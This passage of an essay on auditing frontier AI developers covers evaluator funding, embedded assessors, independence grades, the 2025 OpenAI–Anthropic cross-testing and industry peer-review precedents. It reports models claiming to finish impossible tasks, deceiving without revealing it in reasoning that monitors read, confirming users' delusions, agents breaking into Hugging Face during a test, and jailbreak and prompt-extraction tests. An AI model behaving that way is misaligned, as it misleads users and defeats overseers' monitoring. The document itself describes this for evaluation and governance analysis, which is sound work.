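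The market for AI audits also differs from Gujarat's, where there were hundreds of plants and a few dozen audit firms, so a firm that lost one client could look for another. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so losing one as a client could cost an auditor much of its income. It also takes months to learn how such a company works, and reassigning auditors by lottery every year would waste that knowledge. For complex cases such as financial accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

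### How AI evaluators get money and access in 2026

Several of the best-known AI evaluators don't depend on fees. METR, for example, is funded by donations. But it can see non-public material only if a developer grants access, and the developer can attach conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

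In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for such arrangements on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally, so testing the finished product is too late. The four organisations' agreements with OpenAI differ a good deal.

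- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The agreement fixes the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.
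- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to disagree.

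Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, show how detailed the control can be. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards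 yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing over the scope of the audit. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, Apollo had to make its case on social media. If a regulator had appointed Apollo, the company could have asked the regulator to decide.

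Evaluators can also have commercial interests. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected to struggle to meet demand as a non-profit. It also set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with a tool for monitoring AI agents. If a developer buys the tool, Apollo could be evaluating its own customer, a conflict that separating the teams reduces but doesn't remove.

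Donations to evaluators raise different suspicions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

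He documents connections but no case in which one altered a report, and METR has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. He answers that the public has to judge the structure, whatever the individuals intend. That is fair, but any bias could run in either direction. A donor with a stake in a developer might prefer a mild report, while one who gives because they fear AI might prefer an alarming one. Evaluators already face attacks over their ties to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

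### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and a common fund

Disclosure is the simplest remedy. Readers who know that OpenAI had to approve a post can allow for it. But everyone involved in Gujarat's audits knew that the plants paid their auditors, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Someone who knows that a reading is probably too low still doesn't know the true figure. The Illinois act goes further by banning financial interests between auditor and developer, but it still lets the developer choose and pay the auditor.

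A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining a company they had examined, or from examining a former employer, for perhaps two years. They would then be less tempted to write a report with their next job in mind. This would be a serious drawback in a field with so few qualified people, many of whom have worked for a developer. It also wouldn't reduce the audit firm's interest in next year's fee. Nor would a rule that forces companies to change auditors every few years, as long as the company picks the replacement. Auditors in Gujarat still reported false readings under such a rule.

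Developers could instead pay into a common fund, in proportion to their size, that pays auditors at fixed rates. An auditor would then earn no more for a favorable report. But if Larkfield still chose its auditor, it could hire one of the lenient five. Duflo and colleagues make the same objection to central payment alone.

Somebody other than Larkfield therefore has to choose the auditor. A public body could keep a list of qualified firms and draw one at random. Accreditation would become more useful here, since it could decide which firms get on the list. But the pool may be too small. If five firms qualify and three are excluded because they recently worked for Larkfield, only two are left in the draw. Officials could also keep an awkward firm off the list, and a fair draw would not prevent that. Still, assignment deals most directly with the problem of selection, and the evidence from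 Gujarat supports introducing it together with central payment and back-checks.

### Public auditors for the most sensitive questions

A government could also do the audit itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine existing audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where a few companies dominated the market, failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and public bodies check only the auditors.

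Stein and colleagues would divide AI audits along similar lines. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would test for critical risks where the work needs access to a model's internals or could produce dangerous information. Private auditors under public oversight would handle governance, most security questions and standard benchmarks. A private firm could therefore audit Larkfield's claim B, and a government team could search the model's internals for ways to extract instructions for a biological weapon. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public staff, and suggest funding audits with both public money and industry fees. They based the staffing estimate on a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion, the 2024 figure, so it may well be too low by now.

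The study describes who audits in each industry but not how well they do it, so it doesn't show whether nuclear power's arrangements work well enough to copy. Some of its measures are also rough. For example, it measures how uncertain a risk is partly by the number of pages in the relevant technical standards.

Public auditors have no client to please, but they may face pressure from ministers. PBS News reported that the White House asked for informal reports from officials in a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department. A government that wants its country's developers to outcompete foreign rivals also has a reason to prefer favorable audits. A fixed budget and a legal duty to publish would give public auditors some protection from political pressure.

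### Grading independence

So far, independence has mostly meant freedom from the developer's money and control. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too narrow when an audit examines or uses AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision. They grade three kinds of independence, each from 0 to 3. Principal independence depends on who controls the auditor. Substrate independence depends on whether the auditor and the subject share technical components, such as the underlying model, tools, safeguards or hosting, that could make both fail in the same way. Evidence independence depends on whether the system under audit, its provider or its host could have altered the evidence undetected.

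| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model version, tools, safeguards and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log with an outside witness, so later changes show |
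| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from a protected computing environment that also guards against fabrication at the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness is enough to make an audit unreliable. An auditor under the company's control may sign anything, an auditor that relies on the same model as the company may miss the same faults, and doctored evidence can support any conclusion. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the substrate grade can't be higher than 1.

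Suppose Larkfield has an AI agent run the tests in its safety framework and file the results. Larkfield hires an outside firm to audit this work, so the audit's grade for principal independence is 2. The firm checks the records with its own agent, which runs on an older version of Larkfield's model and uses the same tools, so the substrate grade is 1. The records are on a server where Larkfield's administrators could edit them, so the evidence grade is also 1. The audit scores (2, 1, 1), and its overall grade is 1.

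If a regulator appointed and paid the firm instead, the first number would rise to 3, but the overall grade would stay at 1. The firm could improve the substrate grade by switching to another vendor's model and tools. Larkfield could improve the evidence grade by signing each record and sending a digital fingerprint of the log to an outside witness every day. Together, these two changes would raise the overall grade to 2 for future audits. Earlier records would stay at 1, as would any audit that relied on them.

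Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade can mislead. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team graded (1, 3, 3) finds and reports 51.6 per cent of faults in the worst case, while an outside firm graded (2, 2, 2) finds and reports 45.8 per cent, despite its higher overall grade. These percentages follow from values the two researchers chose, not from measurements of real audits, but they are a good reason to publish all three grades. None of the grades covers completeness, and a perfectly protected log can still omit a model, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to include a statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

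## Review by rival firms

A rival developer has seen many of the same failures in its own models and has built tests to find them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in late August. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind.

### The 2025 exchange

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both Claude models reason in writing before they answer, as do o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through a public API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards to keep them from interrupting the tests. The testers therefore had more access than an ordinary customer, though far less than METR later had at Anthropic.

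Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, which puts an operator's instructions above a user's. In one test, the operator gives the model a password to keep secret and a simulated user tries to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000. When a user pushed against the operator's instructions over several messages, the Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3.

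Other tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, making roughly 1,200 attempts per model. An automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they concluded that the grader's mistakes explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful selection criteria, and the grader marked this as a failure. The Claude models did have one real weakness, as they were more likely than o3 to answer forbidden questions phrased in the past tense.

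The tests for hallucination, or false statements of fact, showed that the models differed more in how readily they answered than in what they knew. Without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

To test for scheming, OpenAI used 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times. In one, testers give the model an impossible programming task and check whether it claims to have finished. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. The researchers also noticed that o3 usually wrote down its plan to lie, while Opus 4 often deceived without mentioning deception in its reasoning, so someone monitoring that reasoning could miss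 it.

Anthropic concentrated on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), help with misuse, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious but regularly sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models. Each company therefore published at least one result that favoured its competitor. This is mildly reassuring about their honesty, although companies that expect to work together again also have a reason to avoid criticising each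 other harshly.

OpenAI warned against reading the results as a ranking, because it knew its own models better and had adjusted its tests very little for Claude. It had also designed the situations to be hard, so the failure rates don't predict how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic gave a similar caution, saying it was looking for the most concerning things a model might try, whether or not the opportunity was likely to arise, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025).

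A less obvious problem is that a company's tests reflect its own models' past faults. OpenAI had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Its human testers had also found many of the multi-message attacks by working on particular OpenAI models, and the company then replayed the same messages to Claude. A rival's model may do well on such a test because nobody has searched for that model's own weak points. Differences between companies' tests can also be useful. Anthropic's tests included conversations about spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing, which OpenAI said went beyond the areas it prioritised internally.

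### What a rival can see

Suppose a competitor tests Larkfield's public model in the same way. With the filter off, it could find that the model explains how to make a poison. With the filter on, it could try a few hundred ordinary harmful requests. If several got through, claim A, that the safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000, would be very hard to believe. The competitor could not check claim B, about the tests Larkfield ran on every model, because it sees no internal records or unreleased models.

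When OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed each other's models, neither opened its records to the other, and every model was already public. The review could reveal faults for the developer to fix, but it came too late to delay a release and provided no evidence on whether either company had followed its own safety framework.

The testing also depended on the companies' goodwill. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. According to Techzine, both companies said this was unrelated to the evaluation. Even so, a reviewer with no right to retest a model can't check whether its faults have been fixed.

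The two companies don't appear to have repeated the exchange in public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, treats such exchanges as one of several possible forms of cooperation between developers, alongside sharing methods and building common test models. The nearest successor, in the summer of 2026, was one-sided. Anthropic (2026) put at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese companies, through simulations in which an AI agent might act against the people it works for. The comparison was broader than the one in 2025, but Anthropic chose the scenarios and also judged its own models.

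In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, proposed that leading developers review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" as participants, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Review before release could prevent harm in a way that the 2025 exercise couldn't, but it would also show competitors what a company was about to sell.

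### A FINRA for AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent arrangement, a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA oversees US brokerage firms, which pay for it and generally have to join before they can deal with the public. It is private but gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. According to the Cato Institute (2026), FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, investigates suspected violations and can expel members, while the SEC supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions.

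The body's staff would do the checking, rather than engineers from a rival developer, so this isn't peer review in the strict sense. But the companies under examination would jointly set up and pay for the examiner, so the same doubt arises about whether each company's interest in catching its rivals is stronger than their common interest in a lenient system.

The idea spread quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026), who proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April, recounts that the three companies each published a plan for federal AI governance in June, and that Google's adopted the FINRA structure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for such a body in a personal essay in July. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition for selling a model. At the time, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei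 favoured a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum that would certify companies and countries.

The US government considered taking part, and the White House had drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

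As 李 describes the plan, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. Its founders haven't decided whether it would also test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, already does some of that testing, but some members of the planning group think its resources may be too small. The founders also haven't decided who would belong. They don't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download, in the first round of assessments.

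The best argument for such a body is that careful companies need protection from careless ones. A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses ground if its competitors don't, even when all of them would prefer that everyone took the month. Lawfare has published a case for industry self-regulation under federal supervision on these grounds, because a common rule removes the disadvantage of being careful. Developers also know the technology, and an industry body could probably revise a test faster than a legislature can revise a law.

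However, the planned body lacks FINRA's most important support, the legal backing that allows FINRA to stop a defiant broker from doing business. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders have not set out any enforcement powers. If the body criticised Google's next model, Google could presumably release it anyway. Brookings has urged governments to accept the companies' offer of common standards only if officials and civil society help write them and somebody can enforce them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody also requires it to fix what they find.

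Accreditation is the most worrying of the proposed functions. Larkfield can already pick a lenient firm from ten qualified ones. If Larkfield and its competitors also controlled the list of qualified firms, they could leave the strict ones off it, and no client would need to search for a lenient auditor. The body could be too lenient with its founders and still be too strict with other companies, which is what small companies fear. Some people in the industry told The Information, whose reporting 李 summarises, that the standards might become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers with no part in writing them.

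The accreditation body's choice of staff could create other conflicts of interest. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who is on the board of OpenAI's foundation, although the organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject well. But if Barnes took the role, METR would presumably want accreditation from a body that its founder advised.

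### When accountants reviewed one another

American accountants have the longest record of formal review by competitors. From 1977, audit firms with publicly traded clients could join a programme run by their professional institute, the AICPA, in which another audit firm reviewed them every three years. The AICPA later made joining the programme a condition of institute membership for these firms. The reviewers studied the firm's quality controls and re-examined the files from a sample of its audits. They gave a clean, modified or adverse opinion, often with a letter listing weaknesses. The opinions were public. The reviewed firm usually chose and paid its reviewer, as the Gujarat plants did with their auditors.

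Auditors' reviews of rival firms lost their credibility when the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. A few weeks later, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, published a clean opinion from its competitor Deloitte. Critics pointed out that none of the largest firms had ever failed a review, and that reviewers customarily left out audits involved in lawsuits, where they might have expected to find the worst work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose own staff inspect the auditors of public companies. They inspect firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

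We can't judge the quality of the reviews in general from one embarrassing case. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined opinions from 1997 to 2003 and found that firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a modified or adverse one. Companies hiring auditors apparently thought the opinions were informative.

Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that PCAOB reports, the government's replacement for peer reviews, were less informative. Clients had responded to peer reviews, but the researchers found no such response to PCAOB reports. They attributed this largely to omissions from the reports, which list faults in particular audits but contain no overall verdict on the firm. The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months.

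Gunny and Zhang (2013), in *PCAOB inspection reports and audit quality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by examining clients' accounts. One of their measures was abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments larger than a company's business would predict. These can be a sign that managers overstated profits and the auditor allowed it. Among smaller audit firms, which the board inspects every three years, those that received seriously critical inspection reports tended to show signs of poorer audits. Peer reviewers' opinions did not distinguish better audits from worse ones.

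These studies measure different things, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to. A client may leave a firm that received an adverse opinion because the opinion is correct, or because the client's own investors will see it and worry, and counting lost clients doesn't separate the two reasons. Abnormal accruals are a closer measure of audit quality, but still an indirect one, because an honest company can have unusual accounts. The samples also come from different periods. The peer reviews took place before a scandal that changed how every auditor worked, and most of the inspections took place after it, under different laws.

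Peer reviewers also gave few bad opinions, which makes the effects of those opinions hard to study. Suppose that 20 of 100 audit firms do poor work and that reviewers criticise five firms, four of them rightly. A client has good reason to leave one of the five, since there is an 80 per cent chance that the firm is poor. A clean opinion is nearly useless to clients, because 16 of the other 95 firms are poor too, which is close to the overall rate. A researcher who compares the two groups' accounts has only five firms on one side, so chance variation could easily hide a difference.

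Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is self-regulated peer review effective at signaling audit quality?*, also found evidence that reviewers saw more than their verdicts conveyed. In records from an insurer of local and regional audit firms, a firm was more likely to face a malpractice claim the more weaknesses its reviewers had listed. A reader can therefore learn more from a letter that lists eight weaknesses under a clean opinion than from the opinion alone. Most of these firms had no publicly traded clients, so the finding may not apply to the large firms that worried Congress.

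*From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of research on reviews of audit firms, reports that direct competitors gave harsher opinions than other reviewers, and that firms tended to change reviewers after a bad opinion. The harsher opinions suggest that competitors don't always protect one another, but they don't establish that competitors were more accurate, since a firm that hopes to win a rival's clients has a motive to exaggerate. The changes of reviewer point to a clearer problem, which is that competitive pressure only helps until the next contract if a company can replace a harsh reviewer.

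The AICPA's rules also bar a firm from reviewing the firm that last reviewed it, because the two could trade lenient opinions. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was reciprocal in this way. The risk was small because the exchange was a pilot with no verdict at stake, but it would be much greater if a bad review could stop a release.

### Nuclear operators

The US nuclear industry has made review by other operators far more demanding. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

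About every two years, a team of staff from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and experienced employees from other plants spends roughly two weeks at a nuclear plant. They watch operators at work, inspect equipment, interview people and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the law. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives of the other companies learn them at a private meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the powerful pressure this put on an executive whose plant had done badly, because he had to sit among the people whose opinion he most valued and who had good reason to be angry with him.

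Nuclear operators had good reason to review one another's plants because an accident at one could hurt every other company. After Three Mile Island, regulators imposed costly new requirements on the whole industry, and many people stopped trusting any reactor. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $100 million per reactor. The operators' mutual insurer, NEIL, also considers grades from INPO, the industry's peer-review body, when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs an operator money even if no accident follows.

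Peer pressure was not always enough. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its managers did little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's top management was to blame, and the chief executive and the president both left. Rees argues that INPO, although separate from the NRC, depends on its power, because managers who ignore their peers know that the NRC can close the plant.

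INPO's system relies on secrecy because plant staff are more likely to admit a mistake if it won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO fought to keep reports it had shared with the NRC from being made public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's decision to withhold them. The public therefore has to judge INPO mainly by how the plants perform. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical US reactor fell from around seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same years and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

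INPO can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years despite visits from both INPO and the NRC. Peers and regulators can miss the same fault when they share assumptions about what a well-run plant looks like.

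### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies had a similar motive to improve. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant's majority owner was a US company, Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to commit to codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and other matters.

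In its first decade or so, Responsible Care had few of INPO's ways of holding members to account. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association didn't require visits from outside teams, tell members how their competitors were doing, or expel companies for falling short. Good and bad members alike displayed the programme's logo to the public.

*Industry self-regulation without sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with companies outside it, using federal records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. The comparison adjusted for each facility's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members' emissions fell no faster than other companies', and some analyses suggested they fell more slowly, so a company could gain a better reputation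 by joining without paying to reduce its emissions.

Companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from others in ways researchers can't see, so the comparison is weaker than the experiment in Gujarat. But later work with other methods gives a similar result for pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

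The same two researchers found a better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), where they estimated that Responsible Care prevented roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A plausible explanation is that members share an interest in preventing explosions, which bring journalists and regulators within hours and hurt the whole industry, while a slow release of solvent may pass unnoticed. If so, self-regulation is weakest for failures that go unnoticed, which an outside check most needs to find.

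In the 2000s the association began to require members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Until then, the programme had relied on companies' own assurances.

Sanctions are probably part of the reason INPO succeeded and Responsible Care, which had none, failed, but the industries also differ in structure. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so one could teach another how to run a safer plant without losing business. Chemical companies sold rival products and guarded their processes. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete and were worried about showing proprietary technology to one another. AI developers are much more like the oil and chemical companies than the nuclear operators of 1979.

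### How far AI developers meet the conditions

Judging by the three industries, successful review by rivals seems to depend on four conditions: one company's failure hurts the others, a bad review has real consequences, the reviewed company doesn't choose its reviewer, and the review doesn't give away trade secrets. Three cases can't prove that this list is complete or that every condition is necessary. Organic farmers who inspect one another's farms, for instance, manage with few trade secrets to protect. Still, the conditions help explain where review worked and where it disappointed.

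AI developers already share some of the risk from one another's failures. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, and 李 reports that the incident made the talks on a standards body more urgent. A catastrophe with one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But a developer may gain from a competitor's smaller failures. If Larkfield's chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, some of Larkfield's customers will move to a rival the same week, and the rival pays no part of the damages. A mutual insurance fund, with each member's premium tied to its reviews, would strengthen developers' common interest in preventing failures, but they have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act to push them into such a fund.

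Real sanctions are mostly missing. The 2025 exercise produced no grade, and the two companies risked only some bad publicity by doing badly. The planned standards body has announced no penalties, and neither the accord with the White House nor the Illinois act attaches any to a competitor's findings. Hassabis's original idea of making reviews a condition for selling a model would come much closer to INPO's position, where a regulator can act when a company ignores its peers. Without something similar, reviews by rival AI firms are more likely to resemble Responsible Care than INPO.

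Nobody assigns reviewers among AI developers either. OpenAI and Anthropic chose each other, and each could have declined. This is probably the easiest gap to close. With six participating companies, a neutral office could draw Larkfield's reviewer at random from the other five, excluding any company Larkfield had reviewed the year before. Better still, it could assemble a team from several companies, as INPO does, so that one competitor's wish to find fault would matter less. The small number of developers limits what a draw can achieve, because the same companies would review each other repeatedly and each would know that it would be reviewed in turn.

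Protecting trade secrets is the hardest problem, and its difficulty depends on the claim being checked. A competitor that tests a released model learns little that a paying customer couldn't. Testing an unreleased model reveals what the company can do and when it might launch. To check claim B, the reviewer would also have to read internal logs, which could show how Larkfield trains its models. Anthropic seems very unlikely to give OpenAI evidence it considers too sensitive for METR to publish. Even if both companies agreed, exchanging product plans may violate antitrust law, which forbids some kinds of cooperation between competitors.

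A developer could use a competitor's knowledge without giving the competitor access to its unreleased model. OpenAI could pass its most difficult tests to a neutral evaluator, who would run them on Anthropic's unreleased model and tell OpenAI nothing about the answers. Anthropic would see which tests its model failed, but the evaluator would keep the remaining questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The evaluator could also run Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's unreleased model. This would supply the unfamiliar scenarios that OpenAI valued in 2025, while the developer could still change the model. Developers would have to give their internal records to auditors who don't build models themselves.

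## How organic farmers and customers certify one another

Shoppers can't tell whether a farmer used synthetic pesticides on a carrot, so they rely on labels to identify organic food. In most countries, an accredited certification body sends an inspector to the farm and then decides whether the farmer may use the label. In a participatory guarantee system, other farmers inspect the farm, sometimes together with customers, and the group decides. The first well-known systems of this kind date from the 1970s, before governments regulated organic food.

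### From the pledge to the certificate

Each group writes its own rules, but *PGS Guidelines* (May, 2019), a manual for the international organic federation IFOAM, describes the usual steps. Suppose a vegetable grower called Rosa wants to join a group near her farm. The group already has a standard, often the national organic standard plus its own rules for checking compliance. Rosa gets a short summary of the standard and signs a pledge to follow it. In groups where some farmers can't write, members may make the pledge aloud in front of the others or on video. Rosa also draws a map of her plots and describes how she farms them, so that visitors can compare the description with what they see.

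Other growers visit the farm at least once a year, often with customers. They work through a checklist, talk to Rosa about her methods and write a report that lists any breaches and suggests how to fix them. Ecovida, a large Brazilian network, requires at least three visitors. The French association Nature & Progrès sends one producer and one customer, and changes the pair for every farm. In New Zealand, local groups have four to eight members, who all visit each member's farm. Some systems also make unannounced visits.

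A committee of members then reads the report and decides whether to certify the farm, although in some groups the visitors decide on the spot. The certificate usually lasts a year, after which Rosa has to pass another visit.

Members agree on the penalties in advance, and these depend on how serious the breach is. In May's examples, Rosa would get a reminder for missing a training day and perhaps a warning for losing the receipts for her supplies. If she kept committing minor breaches, the group would suspend her certificate until she corrected them. It would remove her for using a prohibited pesticide, and could ban her temporarily or permanently for obvious fraud. She can appeal a decision she thinks is unfair.

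### Two million farmers, mostly in India

*The World of Organic Agriculture* (Willer, Trávníček and Schlatter, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that counted 343 participatory systems, of which 272 were operating and the rest were still being set up. There were 223 in 2019. The systems had certified 1,972,966 producers, but 98 per cent were in India, nearly all in one programme, PGS India. The rest of the world had just under 40,000. The total is therefore weak evidence about the small, self-run groups that researchers have mostly studied.

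The governments of Brazil, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, India, Mexico and Peru recognise participatory certification, according to Willer and colleagues. According to *Participatory Guarantee Systems, a more inclusive organic certification alternative?* (2023), a study of a group in Costa Rica, 15 countries had done so by 2022. Costa Rican farmers with a participatory certificate may sell their produce as organic at home, but they need accredited certification to export it. The European Union doesn't recognise participatory certificates for organic food. In the United States, a participatory network avoids the need for official recognition by calling its label "Certified Naturally Grown" instead of "organic".

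### Compared with an accredited certifier

*Participatory Guarantee Systems* (Cuéllar-Padilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the procedures of eight participatory systems in Spain with those of three certification bodies, two public and one private. The two approaches differ mainly in who carries out the steps, which on paper are much the same: someone visits the farm, someone else reviews the report, and a decision follows.

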